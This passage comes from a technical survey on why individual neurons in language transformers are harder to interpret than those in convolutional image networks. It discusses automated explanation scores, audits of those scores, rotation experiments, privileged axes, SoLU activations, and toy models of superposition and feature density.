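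Scores also fell from early to late layers, and they fell steeply when the team applied the method to larger models. OpenAI suggests that larger models may score worse because later layers are harder to explain. Foote and colleagues found a similar decline with depth using a different method, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*. They represented each neuron as a graph of the token sequences that activate it. The graphs predicted activations accurately in early layers and gradually less accurately in later ones, although the model they studied had an unusual activation function.

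A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 failed to find it. OpenAI's results give some support to both possibilities. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and more capable models wrote better ones than weaker models. GPT-4's descriptions also improved when the team asked it to think of counterexamples and then revise the text using the neuron's activations. Training the studied model with a different activation function raised scores too, which suggests that the network's design also affects them. OpenAI found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't explain well, while most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". The less trivial neurons the researchers noticed included some for similes and one for breaks in a pattern.

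However, GPT-4's descriptions scored much higher for some combinations of neurons than for single neurons. The team started with random combinations of many neurons in layer 10, called directions, and had GPT-4 describe each one. They adjusted the direction until its activations matched GPT-4's predictions more closely, then repeated the process. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the final directions scored 0.718 on average, better than about 98.5% of neurons. GPT-4's limits as a describer therefore can't fully explain the low neuron scores. The comparison favours the directions, because the search selected them for a high score. It also doesn't show whether GPT-2 XL uses them.

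Some of the shortfall comes from requiring a single short description for each neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that sorts a neuron's activations into several groups by meaning, describes each group, and revises the descriptions by checking them against the activations. These descriptions predicted activations significantly better than descriptions written in one pass. The neurons were as polysemantic as before, but some of their behaviour that had looked like noise turned out to have a pattern. OpenAI had listed this possibility among its caveats, and had also noted that some neurons might represent a single concept that people have no word for. It also warned that a high-scoring description might fail on unusual text, since its own method finds only correlations, not what causes the neuron to fire.

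### How far to trust a high score

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* checked 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8, where the method had done best. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted it, and the researchers put these into sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted its description, and only half of the phrases that made it fire fitted the description. A neuron with the description "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one for four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

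The researchers explain how a poor description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as firing on "2000" and "2001". The five excerpts that excite it most will all contain "2000", and the description predicts those correctly. The mistake shows up only if "2001" happens to occur in one of the five random excerpts. If a fraction $q$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of this is

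$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If "2001" appeared in one excerpt out of a thousand, the test would miss the mistake about 99.5% of the time, even though the description is wrong about half of what it covers.

The audit treats any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response to an unrelated word counts as much as a strong one. A description could therefore get the strong activations right and still do badly. Neurons' explanation scores had almost no correlation with their audit results (−0.1), but all 300 neurons had explanation scores between 0.8 and 1, a range too narrow to reveal much of a trend.

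The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect a concept from several neurons at once. They measured it by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that accounts for both false positives and false negatives. F1 was 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose descriptions were closest to the concept, and 0.69 with 16 neurons picked at random from a layer. The descriptions were therefore little help in choosing neurons.

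Researchers tested whether a neuron had the effect its description implied, using tasks that GPT-2 XL gets right every time, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the activation of a supposed "year" neuron with its value from a sentence about a different year. If the model relied on that neuron for the year, its answer should have changed to match, but they found no evidence that the neuron controlled the answer in this way. This is a demanding test for a single neuron because other neurons may carry the same information and outweigh the change.

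### Ratings by people

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) had graduate students in natural language processing look for patterns in the text that activated a small language model's neurons. The model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia articles. The researchers picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all, and found the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. The students then noted every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25.

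They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. These patterns covered 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings, depending on the layer. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", one in the sixth layer to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. In the first nine layers most patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word. In the later layers most were about meaning, and deleting the last word reduced the activation less.

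Geva and colleagues concluded that the neurons detect patterns people can recognise, but the average of 3.6 patterns per neuron could equally be evidence that the neurons are polysemantic. Neither conclusion follows from the count alone. One sentence can show two patterns at once, as the "military" and "base" example does, so several patterns may belong to one meaning. But the students saw only the strongest activations, where a neuron is likely to look most consistent, and a single student judged each neuron.

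Geva and colleagues also took the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream and converted it into a ranking of possible next tokens. In the first ten layers, the top token almost never matched the word that came next in the example that activated the neuron most strongly. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance. So some late neurons recognise a kind of text and also promote its likely continuation. But layers usually combine the effects of many neurons. Hundreds were active in each layer on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it.

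Bricken and colleagues designed their ratings to avoid relying on the strongest activations. They divided the activation range of each neuron, and of each feature in their sparse autoencoder, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, then rated the examples without knowing whether they came from a neuron or a feature. He gave up to 3 points for his confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was, for a maximum of 14.

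The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't suggest what it might represent. The median for feature intervals was 12. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features, a small sample, and nobody repeated the ratings independently. Two automated tests also favored features. In the first, Anthropic's model Claude predicted the activations of features much better than those of neurons. In the second, Claude used a description of a unit to judge whether the unit made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

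The model has only 512 neurons, so each has to help represent many features. The autoencoder found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but no neuron was equivalent to it. The neuron whose activity best matched that feature responds to a mixture of languages other than English. Bricken and colleagues consider this a sensible use of superposition, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once. The neuron closest to a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

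Neel Nanda, who repeated the work on another one-layer model, found that only 4% of the autoencoder's features could each be explained by a single neuron. Another 4% needed between two and ten neurons, and the remaining 92% involved many. A statistical test still showed that the features had some tendency to line up with the neurons' axes.

### Neurons for contexts

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started with known properties of text and looked for neurons that matched them. They studied seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 properties, including the language of a passage, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, and facts about people.

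For each property, they trained a classifier that could use at most $k$ neurons of a layer, a method they call sparse probing. With $k = 1$, the classifier uses the single neuron that best separates text with the property from text without it. If adding more neurons hardly improves accuracy, that neuron probably carries most of the information about the property, but if accuracy keeps climbing, the property is probably spread over many neurons. The errors also help show what a neuron represents. A neuron that fires on all French text but also on much other text may be polysemantic, or may represent something broader than French. One that fires only on French text but misses a lot of it may represent something narrower, such as French nouns.

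Whether a neuron appears to represent a specific concept can depend on the comparison text. If a test for politicians compares their names with random words, a neuron for people in general will look like a politician neuron. If the test compares them only with other people's names, a neuron for anything political will also pass.

Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in the middle layers that seemed to represent a context, such as a particular language or Python code. In the early layers, they found that the models represent many combinations of words in superposition. For example, "social security" means something different from its two words separately, and there are far more such phrases than neurons. A model can represent the phrase with several neurons that each also fire on a different set of unrelated phrases. Only "social security" makes all of them fire together, and a later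 layer can detect this by adding up their activations. From the size of the weights and biases in each layer, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest.

They cautioned that conclusive statements about a neuron having only one meaning "remain methodologically out of reach". A neuron can separate French from other European languages perfectly in a test and still respond to something the test didn't include. Their method also searches a layer for the neuron that best matches a chosen property, so it can show that clean neurons exist but not how common they are. The OpenAI survey covered every neuron, but it measured only the share that GPT-4 could describe.

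This difference helps reconcile two results about depth that seem to conflict. GPT-4's descriptions worked best in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found the most superposition. An early neuron that fires on a few unrelated words has several meanings, but a list of those words may predict its activations quite well. A middle-layer neuron that responds to a certain kind of document may have one meaning that is hard to recognise from a few 64-token excerpts. If so, the explanation score partly measures how well individual words predict a neuron's activations.

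The results on model size also differ. OpenAI's scores fell as models grew, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models used fewer neurons per property on average. As models grew, some properties gained a dedicated neuron, some split into finer properties, and others showed no clear trend. Both results can be true if larger models have more dedicated neurons for the properties people think to test, and also many more neurons for things that are hard to describe.

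GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and the other models in these studies were small even by the standards of the time. Researchers who audited newer language models in 2026 reported far higher shares of interpretable neurons.

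## The explanation from network design: shared weights, local filters and fixed axes

Convolutional networks and transformers differ in several design features that could affect how readable their neurons are. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, called convolutional networks natural candidates for studying single units because earlier work had found that their channels act as templates for detecting concepts.

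A convolutional network applies each filter at every position of the image, so training adjusts the filter's weights for all positions at once. This favours detectors of things that can appear anywhere, such as edges, over filters that help only in one corner. Each filter also covers only a small patch, which has room for only a few useful patterns. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones, as InceptionV1 does when it builds curve detectors from smaller curve detectors. A detector that mixed unrelated things would be less useful for this, because every later filter that used it would have to separate them again. ReLU also makes the channels a privileged basis, and the next layer has separate weights for each channel. Both encourage a feature to line up with a single channel.

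Each step is plausible, but several of them apply equally to the MLP layers of a transformer.

### Weight sharing

If a convolutional filter is only one position wide and one position high, the formula for its channel becomes

$$a_k(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k + \sum_{c} W_k[c]\; x_c(i,j)\Big)$$

This formula also describes an MLP neuron, apart from the activation function, with a token in place of an image position. An MLP layer is in effect a convolution of width one along the text. The amount of weight sharing is also similar in mixed3b and GPT-2 XL, so weight sharing alone can't explain the gap in interpretability.

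Weight sharing reduces the number of neurons that people have to study. Without it, every position in mixed3b's 28 by 28 grid would need its own version of each of the 480 channels. The layer would then have 376,320 separately trained neurons, more than all of GPT-2 XL, and nobody could examine each one even if they were all as simple as edge detectors.

Training an image network without weight sharing and comparing it with a convolutional one would show whether sharing also makes each neuron more interpretable. Locally connected networks allow this comparison because they keep the small windows but give each position its own weights. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) trained some as controls for a model of the visual cortex in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*. These networks learned to recognise 565 kinds of object, with the same number of units and the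 same settings as a set of convolutional networks. The researchers then measured how units in the last layer responded to faces, tools and places, using 500 images of each. Both kinds of network had units with different preferences scattered among one another, so such preferences can develop without weight sharing. But a unit counts as preferring faces even if it responds only somewhat more to them than to the other categories, and the researchers didn't test whether a short description captured what any unit does.

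Other research on locally connected networks has concentrated on how well they learn. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021), Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues report that locally connected networks do significantly worse than convolutional ones. Adding a periodic "sleep-like" phase, which makes neurons in different places respond alike to the same input, brought them close to convolutional performance on ImageNet. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) proves that weight sharing gives no benefit on one type of problem, where the answer depends on a short pattern of neighbouring inputs. Neither paper measured how interpretable the neurons were, so they leave open whether weight sharing affects interpretability.

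Some image networks end in fully connected layers, whose neurons have neither shared weights nor local windows. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that the hidden neurons in two such layers tend to respond to mixtures of concepts. Optimising an image to activate one of these neurons kept producing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. We would expect such mixtures if shared weights and local windows make neurons more interpretable. However, these layers are also near the end of the network, so their depth could be the cause. Some of their neurons also produced a single clear subject, such as an arch.

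Na and colleagues ran the experiment the other way round and used convolutions on text. They studied character-level networks that classify or translate text. For each channel, they collected the training sentences with the highest average activation and broke them into phrases, words and parts of words. They repeated each candidate until it filled a whole sentence ("the ball the ball the ball"), measured how strongly the channel responded, and kept the best three. One channel in a translation network matched "legal", "law" and "legislative", and another matched words such as "should", "would" and "not". To check the matches, they measured the selectivity of each channel $u$:

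$$\mathrm{Sel}_u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\max_s a_u(s) - \min_s a_u(s)}$$

Here $\mu_+$ is the channel's average activation on sentences that contain one of its three concepts, $\mu_-$ is its average on sentences that contain none of them, and the denominator is the full range of its activations over the training sentences. In every dataset, sentences with the matched concepts activated the channels significantly more than random sentences did.

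Some channels in text convolutions respond to recognisable words, but so do some neurons in GPT-2 XL. Na and colleagues' test is also lenient. They took each channel's concepts from the sentences that activated it most, which guarantees some advantage over other sentences, and a channel that responded to three unrelated words would pass. They didn't test a transformer for comparison, and their selectivity score can't be converted into a share of interpretable channels. Their results therefore can't show that convolution makes language neurons easier to interpret.

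### Small windows and a stream without axes

The size of the window does differ between the two kinds of network. The part of the image that can affect a neuron is its receptive field, and in a convolutional network it grows gradually. If layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ positions wide that move $s_l$ positions at a time, the receptive field after $L$ layers is

$$r_L = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{m<l} s_m$$

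pixels wide. Three layers of filters three positions wide, moving one position at a time, give a field of 7 pixels. If they move two positions at a time, the field is 15 pixels. The early neurons have no access to anything larger, so they can only detect small patterns.

An MLP neuron processes a single token position, but attention can bring in information from earlier tokens before the first MLP layer. A transformer therefore has no stage at which its design forces neurons to be simple. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports very little progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any ordinary transformer, despite significant effort. In InceptionV1, by contrast, the early layers were the easiest place to start.

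In AlexNet, raters accepted a larger share of neurons as interpretable in the last convolutional layer than in the first. If small windows were the main cause of interpretability, that share should be highest in the first layer and fall with depth. Part of the difference between the layers may arise because textures are hard to describe in words. When Zhou and colleagues had a second group check the descriptions people had written for interpretable first-layer neurons, the group accepted 92% of those for colours but only 68% of those for textures. Still, small windows can't explain why neurons late in the network, which take input from much of the picture, respond to whole objects. Zhou and colleagues found more detectors for objects and scenes in the later layers of every design they tested.

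The other difference is how one layer reads another. A filter in InceptionV1 has a separate weight for every input channel, so it can take in a few channels and ignore the rest. In a transformer, neuron $n$ adds its vector $\mathbf{v}_n$ to the residual stream, and a later neuron $m$ reads the stream with its own vector $\mathbf{w}_m$. Ignoring rescaling and any attention in between, the connection between them has the strength

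$$\mathbf{w}_m \cdot \mathbf{v}_n$$

In GPT-2 XL, these vectors have 1,600 entries, while each layer has 6,400 neurons. The vectors the neurons write therefore can't all be at right angles, and a later neuron can't set its connections to all 6,400 independently. A neuron that reads from one earlier neuron will usually pick up others as well, so a transformer benefits less from keeping each feature on its own neuron.

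Elhage and colleagues expected more superposition in the residual stream because it has no privileged basis, but the MLP neurons themselves do have one. A running sum between layers also doesn't rule out interpretable neurons: ResNet has one, and it had detectors for the most concepts in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. (ResNet does apply ReLU to the sum, which keeps the axes of its stream special.)

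### Rotating the axes

For some time it was unclear whether single neurons in image networks had any special status. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that they had none and that the meaning lay in the space of activations as a whole. They collected the images with the highest values of $\langle\phi(x), e_i\rangle$, the activation of neuron $i$, where $\phi(x)$ is a layer's activations for image $x$. They did the same for $\langle\phi(x), v\rangle$, where $v$ is a random direction that mixes many neurons. In both a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, the images for random directions had as much in common as those for neurons. For example, one random direction in the digit network picked out digits with a rounded top stroke.

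But Szegedy and colleagues judged each direction only by looking at its top images, a test on which people find themes even for arbitrary directions. Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison with Network Dissection, which scores a unit over a whole dataset. To see what they expected a rotation to do, suppose that neuron $x_1$ fires for dogs and neuron $x_2$ for cars. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

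$$y_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The pair still carries the same information, but $y_1$ now fires for both dogs and cars. If most directions matched interpretable concepts, rotating a layer would change which concepts its units match but not how many. If training had aligned the concepts with the neurons, rotation should reduce that number.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation $Q$ to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The rotated units detected 80% fewer different concepts. Smaller rotations, $Q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, reduced the number by less. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, the number of concepts fell in both.

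The next layer can undo the rotation by first multiplying by $Q^T$, which leaves every classification unchanged. Zhou and colleagues also retrained AlexNet's top layers from scratch, once on the rotated activations and once on the originals. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so a network can classify almost equally well with far fewer interpretable units.

The same study helps explain what Szegedy and colleagues saw. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but over the whole dataset the direction matched the concept less well than the best single unit did. The evidence favours Bau and colleagues on this point, at least for concepts that have a label in Broden.

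However, convolution with ReLU doesn't determine how strongly features line up with neurons. Bau and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which brings each channel's activations to a common average and spread during training. Accuracy was about the same (50.5%, against 50.0% without it), but the number of detectors dropped significantly. They suspected that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, though they didn't test this. In a version without fully connected layers, tripling the width of the last convolutional layer to 768 units produced many more detectors at similar accuracy, but going up to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. This fits the idea that features share neurons when there aren't enough neurons for each feature to have its own, but the task might also need only a limited number of concepts.

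### Directions that beat single neurons

The rotation test is a weak test because it compares neurons with random directions. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared them with directions chosen to fit the activations. They took an early layer with 256 neurons from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and averaged each neuron's activations over all positions. They then grouped the activation vectors with the K-means algorithm and used the centre of each group as a direction.

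To score a direction, they found the five images that activated it most and used another image network to measure how similar these looked. Directions from K-means scored higher than neurons and directions from a sparse autoencoder. In a second task, a program had to use a direction's top images to predict which of two new images would activate the direction more. K-means directions again did better than neurons, including when the task used less extreme activations.

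These results are consistent with those of Bau and colleagues, because neurons can be much more interpretable than random directions and still less interpretable than well-chosen ones. Gorton's missing curve detectors also suggest this. When Klindt and colleagues added the activations of two neurons, the sum was usually less interpretable than the better neuron alone, but for a good fraction of pairs it was more interpretable. Adding a second neuron helped least when the first already had a high score, as one would expect if some features already line up with neurons.

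The size of the advantage is harder to judge, because the score favours K-means. The method groups images with similar activations, and the score is higher for directions whose top images look similar. In an untrained network, K-means directions also scored higher than neurons. Training did shift what both directions and neurons responded to, from simple properties such as colour towards image classes. The similarity measure agreed only moderately with human judgements, and only for early layers, so the result provides little evidence about the object detectors later in the network.

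### Why networks might share the same axes

Networks that start training from different random weights often end up with matching neurons, which we would not expect if the choice of axes were arbitrary. *Convergent Learning* (2015) reports near-perfect matches between many single units in separately trained image networks, although other units had no counterpart. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) describes a version of the rotation test for pairs of networks. Two copies of a ResNet trained from different starting weights matched best on their own axes, and the match weakened gradually as one network's axes were rotated. The same pattern held for networks with different designs and different training data.

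In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to brains. They found that axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks of different designs, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. They also report that these axes let the system work with fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

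The activation function is a likely reason for this. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) distinguishes two ways networks can be alike. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's. In strong alignment, each neuron in one network matches a single neuron in the other, except for its scale. The theory's main result is that weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment if the task is hard enough.

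A simple case shows how an activation function can have this effect. Suppose an invertible matrix $A$ relates two networks' activations just before a ReLU, and a matrix $B$ relates them just after it:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(A\mathbf{z}) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{z}) \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{z}$$

The right side can bend only where an entry of $\mathbf{z}$ passes through zero. Each output on the left bends where the product of a row of $A$ and $\mathbf{z}$ passes through zero. For the bends to coincide, each row of $A$ must have exactly one nonzero entry, so every neuron in one network is a rescaled copy of a neuron in the other.

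Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, rewarding half for matching a layer of a reference network and half for differing from it. The networks rewarded for matching classified images more accurately at every layer tested, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues see this as support for the idea that good axes help when the activation function acts on each neuron separately. But their similarity measure depends on the activations as a whole as well as on single neurons, so the networks trained to differ may also have lost useful information.

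The shared axes need not make sense to people. For example, two networks could both have a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. Klindt and colleagues offer one reason why some axes might be readable. Three neurons have eight possible combinations of positive and negative values. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so one combination leaves all three neurons active, three leave two active, three leave one active, and one leaves none. When only one neuron is active, it must represent all the inputs that produce that combination by itself. Klindt and colleagues predicted that neurons that tend to fire alone would be more interpretable, and in the ResNet layer they tested, they were. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that interpretability depends on how often neurons are active together as well as on the activation function.

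These reasons for expecting special axes also apply to transformer MLP layers, so something else must explain why so many neurons in those layers are hard to interpret.

### Changing the activation function in a language model

Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of design in language models directly, by replacing the usual activation function with one meant to discourage superposition. They called it a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

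$$\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} * \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive fractions that add up to one, and the function multiplies each value by its fraction. Large values therefore suppress small ones, and a signal spread over several neurons shrinks:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(4,0,0,0) \approx (4,0,0,0), \qquad \mathrm{SoLU}(1,1,1,1) = \left(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14\right)$$

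By itself, the change made the neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU, which rescales a layer's values to a standard average and spread. The models they tested therefore differed from ordinary ones in both the activation function and the extra LayerNorm.

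"Softmax Linear Units" compared ordinary and SoLU models of five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Some of the authors rated 60 randomly chosen neurons from each model, without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages on which it fired strongly and had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

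Among models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons from each model, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. The gap at the four smaller sizes is too consistent to be chance. One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, saw a larger increase, from about 20% to 60%.

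The activation function accounts for only part of the increase. Elhage and colleagues also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and its share of readable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two. Still, they raised the share in language models without changing the training text or how the models share weights, which is the clearest evidence that design affects how interpretable language neurons appear. The 35% for ordinary models is far above the 1.7% for GPT-2 XL, probably in large part because raters only had to explain the strongest activations.

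With SoLU, the researchers could understand many neurons in early layers that they could not understand before. Three neurons responded to the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none responded to it in English. In the middle layers, one neuron fired on numbers only when they were counts of people.

However, the extra LayerNorm may have let superposition back in. LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of its input, so it gives $(0.2, 0, 0.2, 0)$ and $(2, 0, 2, 0)$ practically the same output. If SoLU shrinks a signal because it is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm can enlarge it again. The denominator of the softmax even cancels out completely:

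$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf{x})) = \mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x} * \exp(\mathbf{x}))$$

The suppression that makes the neurons look clean therefore never reaches the rest of the model. The raters saw it because they worked with activations from before the LayerNorm.

One of the researchers looked for signs of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, though the check was informal and not blinded. Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU models have two kinds of features, some lined up with neurons and others hidden in small activations, where they may be harder to study than in an ordinary model. They took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence that the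 model needs superposition.

They later also became more pessimistic about their test. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to make the strongest activations clean.

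## The explanation from the data: denser features and spatial structure

Convolutional networks and transformers both have activation functions that favour putting a feature on a single neuron, so the difference in interpretability may come from the data. One possible reason is how often features occur. Two features that share a neuron interfere whenever both are present, so sharing causes more interference when the features are common. Edges, curves and patches of fur are common in photographs, while text refers to a vast number of things that each come up rarely. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example, since language models have information about several of them even though their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. If this explanation is right, image networks perform better when each common feature has its own neuron, and language models perform better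 when rare features share neurons.

Another version is about space. Visual features recur at different angles, form smooth families and combine by position, and word meanings mostly don't.

### When sharing pays

The smallest example has two features and room for only one number. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work it through for features that are either present (1) or absent (0), each independently with probability $p$. To share the number, the network stores one feature as +1 and the other as −1, then separates them with a ReLU:

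$$h = f_1 - f_2, \qquad \hat f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$$

If at most one feature is present, the network recovers both values exactly. If both are present, they cancel, and the network reads both as absent, with an error of 1 on each. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. The alternative is to store the first feature exactly and always guess the average, $p$, for the second, which costs $p(1-p)$. Sharing is cheaper when

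$$2p^2 < p(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac13$$

| How often each feature is present | Error from sharing | Error from keeping one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |

At $p = 0.5$, sharing produces twice as much error as keeping one feature, and at $p = 0.01$ it produces about a fiftieth as much.

The crossing point depends on the details of the model. Shi and colleagues compare sharing with a network that outputs zero for the missing feature, which gives a loss of $p$ and moves the crossing to 1/2. It also moves to 1/2 if the sharing network can output a small positive value whenever $h$ is zero. They review another toy model, with a quadratic objective, in which features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. (Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature, measured from its mean, divided by the square of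 its variance.) For a feature that is either present or absent, the kurtosis is $1/(p(1-p)) - 3$, which is above 3 when $p$ is below about 0.21. The limit on $p$ in these models therefore ranges from about a fifth to a half.

All of this depends on the ReLU. With a purely linear decoder, sharing leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. The total error is $p(1-p)$, the same as from keeping only one feature, so making the features rarer doesn't favor sharing.

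Very rare features can share in much larger groups. Suppose $k$ independent features share a neuron and one of them is present. The chance that at least one of the others is present too is

$$1 - (1-p)^{k-1}$$

If a feature is to coincide with another on the same neuron less than 5% of the time, at most six features can share that neuron when each is present at 1% of positions. About 51,000 can share it when each is present once in a million tokens. The practical limit is far lower, because the network would still need other neurons to distinguish the 51,000 features. Still, the difference shows why a long tail of rare features might favour polysemantic neurons.

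The two-feature example models a bottleneck, where a network compresses features and then recovers them. An MLP neuron computes something new, and if it uses a ReLU, it has no negative outputs to represent a second feature. Elhage and colleagues modeled this more closely with a toy network that had to compute the absolute value of 100 features using 40 hidden neurons. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, giving each feature its own two neurons would cover only 20 features. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were often present, but when they were rare enough, the network mixed several features in each neuron and covered more than 20. At intermediate frequencies, neurons for the most important features tended to represent only one feature, while others became polysemantic.

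A feature's importance, or how much it helps with the task, therefore matters as well as its frequency. Gurnee and colleagues predict from the toy models that the most common and important features get their own neurons, while rarer or less important ones increasingly share. The cleanest image neurons are thus weak evidence for the density argument in particular. Edges are common, but they also help to recognise almost any object, so they might get their own neurons for either reason.

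### Dense per image or per position

Edges and curves seem common partly because people tend to count them per picture. A channel in mixed3b produces 784 numbers for each image, one per position. If a feature is present at 0.5% of positions, and positions are independent, the chance that it appears somewhere in the image is

$$1 - 0.995^{784} \approx 0.98$$

Real image features cluster (a long edge, for example, runs through many neighbouring positions), so the true share of images containing a given feature would be lower. Likewise, a feature present on 0.5% of tokens would appear in over 99% of passages of 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 XL can process at once. So a feature can appear in nearly every image without being denser than a language feature that appears in nearly every passage.

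Interference depends on the rate per position, because a channel computes each number in its map separately. If one channel responds to both curves and fur, a curve in the top left corner doesn't affect its response to fur in the bottom right. At a rate of 0.5% per position, two independent features coincide at one position in 40,000. In the two-feature example, sharing would then give a loss of 0.00005, and keeping only one feature would give a loss of about 0.005, roughly a hundred times as much. Sharing is therefore better in the toy model even for a feature that appears in 98% of images.

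Elhage and colleagues assume that features are rare in both kinds of data. They point out that most positions in an image don't contain a horizontal edge, a curve or a dog's head, just as most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. The density argument is therefore only that visual features are less rare than text features and that fewer of them are worth representing, so a layer with a few hundred channels comes closer to having one for each. Even this is only partly true of mixed3b, where Gorton's autoencoders found curve features that had no neuron of their own.

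Frequency also isn't quite the right quantity, because the error in the example comes from the two features being present together. If they aren't independent, the cost of sharing is

$$2\,P(f_1 = 1 \text{ and } f_2 = 1)$$

which can be close to zero for two common features. Arcs bending at different angles seldom pass through the same spot, for instance, so one channel could serve two of them cheaply. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together were the ones that training preferred to overlap, while features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room. The "double curve" neurons of mixed3b may be an example of this kind of sharing. But the ten curve detectors each have one angle, although sharing should have been cheap for them as well, and the density argument doesn't explain why.

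### Measured activation rates

Measuring feature density directly would require a list of a network's features and a record of where each one is present. Researchers have neither, so they measure how often neurons are active instead.

Many of the figures for convolutional networks come from engineers trying to skip multiplications by zero. In *SCNN*, Parashar, Rhu and colleagues (2017) examined AlexNet, VGG and InceptionV1 after removing the weights closest to zero and retraining, and report that 50 to 70% of activations are typically zero. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017) cites an earlier finding that, on average, 44% of the inputs to convolutional layers are zero. Channels in these networks are therefore active at roughly a third to a half of all positions.

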